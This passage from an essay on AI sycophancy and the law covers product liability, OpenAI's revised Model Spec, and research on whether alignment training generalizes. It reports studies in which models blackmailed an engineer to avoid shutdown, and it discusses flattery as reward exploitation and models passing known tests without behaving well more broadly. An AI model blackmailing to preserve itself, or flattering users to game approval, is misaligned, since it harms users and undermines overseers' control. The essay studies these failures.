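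Product liability can apply to any decision that made the model unsafe, including the weight on each reward signal. It can also discourage candor. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers helps other developers, but plaintiffs' lawyers can use it too. A company that measures sycophancy and launches anyway creates evidence against itself, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody measure it. Courts generally exclude a company's later fixes from evidence, which addresses part of this problem. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court held that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims, which are central to many of the suits against OpenAI. Courts can reduce the incentive not to test by treating a failure to test for a known danger as negligence in itself.

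A duty of loyalty wouldn't necessarily forbid training on approval signals. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer that ignored such clicks would serve its users badly. The duty would apply when a company knows that a signal rewards harmful flattery and keeps it because flattered users renew their subscriptions. A strict duty of confidentiality could make better training harder. To learn whether a reply helped a user, a developer has to follow what happened to that user afterward, and the duty might bar it from using that information without the user's consent.

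### What companies say they train for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI rewrote it on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is now based on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care.

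Two of these bear directly on counseling. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. Under the new text, models should also consider earlier conversations and memories when working out what someone wants. An assistant that did this would still consider Dale's remark about the insurance money when he went back to his complaint.

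OpenAI's Model Spec now rejects training for approval alone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need it. In the passage's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help him think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what he will eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

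Anthropic describes a similar aim in its constitution for Claude. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that saying something hard to hear, without being harsh, can be a way of caring for people, which is close to what people expect of a good therapist.

These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI built to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the Spec or in its 2025 accounts of the GPT-4o update how much weight it gives user approval.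 A regulator or a jury would learn more from that number than from the five values.

### Whether such training carries over

A developer can't train a model on every conversation a distressed person might have, so what the model learns from some situations must carry over to others. The most detailed recent evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

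Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the test, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on examples of an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma matched the best result from direct practice, about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

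The practice examples improved the model's score on the test they resembled, but not its behavior in broader audits. A legislature that wrote a fixed set of test messages into law would risk the same result. Developers would train on those messages, every model would pass, and nobody would know how the models treated someone like Dale. Regulators would do better to keep their tests private and change them often.

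Advice to users was very effective training material, which is encouraging for counseling. But Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and sabotage, not whether a model still tells a lonely user the truth after four weeks. They also warn that their methods don't replace good rewards, and they wouldn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Flattery is an example of such exploitation, since it earns a high score without helping anyone.

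Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, which singles out the methods that generalized best, but it suggests that even a company that works hard on the problem can't count on success.

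Removing bad examples isn't a dependable fix either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a Gemini model had picked up from another model's example replies. For two of the traits, deleting a small set of prompts didn't remove the behavior, but having a different model write the replies to those prompts did. They didn't study flattery, but a company that responded to New York's law by deleting flattering replies from its training data could find that its model still flatters users.

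Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of intended values before ordinary alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had read. Two companies could therefore follow the same legally required training procedure and get different assistants, which is a good argument for regulating how models behave instead of prescribing how to train them.

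### The charge of paternalism

One objection to training for welfare is that nobody asked the company to decide what is good for Dale, an adult who wanted help with a complaint. If the developer rewards replies that lead to outcomes it approves of, such as keeping a job, staying married or drinking less, its assistant will nudge more than a billion people toward one company's idea of how to live. That is much more power than any therapist has, and users would have trouble noticing it.

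Training on approval doesn't avoid the problem, though. It also shapes how people see their lives, as the experiments on quarrels found, and the developer still chooses whose approval counts and when to measure it. A person's immediate reaction is a poor guide to what he wants. Someone who asks a friend to read an angry letter before he sends it usually hopes the friend will tell him if sending it would be a mistake, even though he won't enjoy hearing it.

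A developer can avoid most of the paternalism by scoring what the assistant does instead of what the user decides. Reply B would earn its welfare score for warning Dale about the weak accusation and asking about the insurance money. The score would be the same whether he softened the complaint or sent it as it was. The assistant would lose points if it hid relevant facts, refused lawful help to change his decision, or kept repeating a warning he had already considered. This approach is close to the position in OpenAI's new Spec and to Justice Kaufman's minimal duty for unlicensed counselors.

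The approach still requires judging what is worth raising. Asking about suicide is easy to defend because the harm is irreversible and the question takes one line. Asking every user who mentions a glass of wine whether he drinks too much would be very irritating. Some people will also want flattery. OpenAI offered users a choice of personalities after the GPT-4o episode, and an adult who prefers a warm, admiring assistant should be able to have one. But someone in a manic episode would probably choose one too, and would especially welcome its advice to quit his job.
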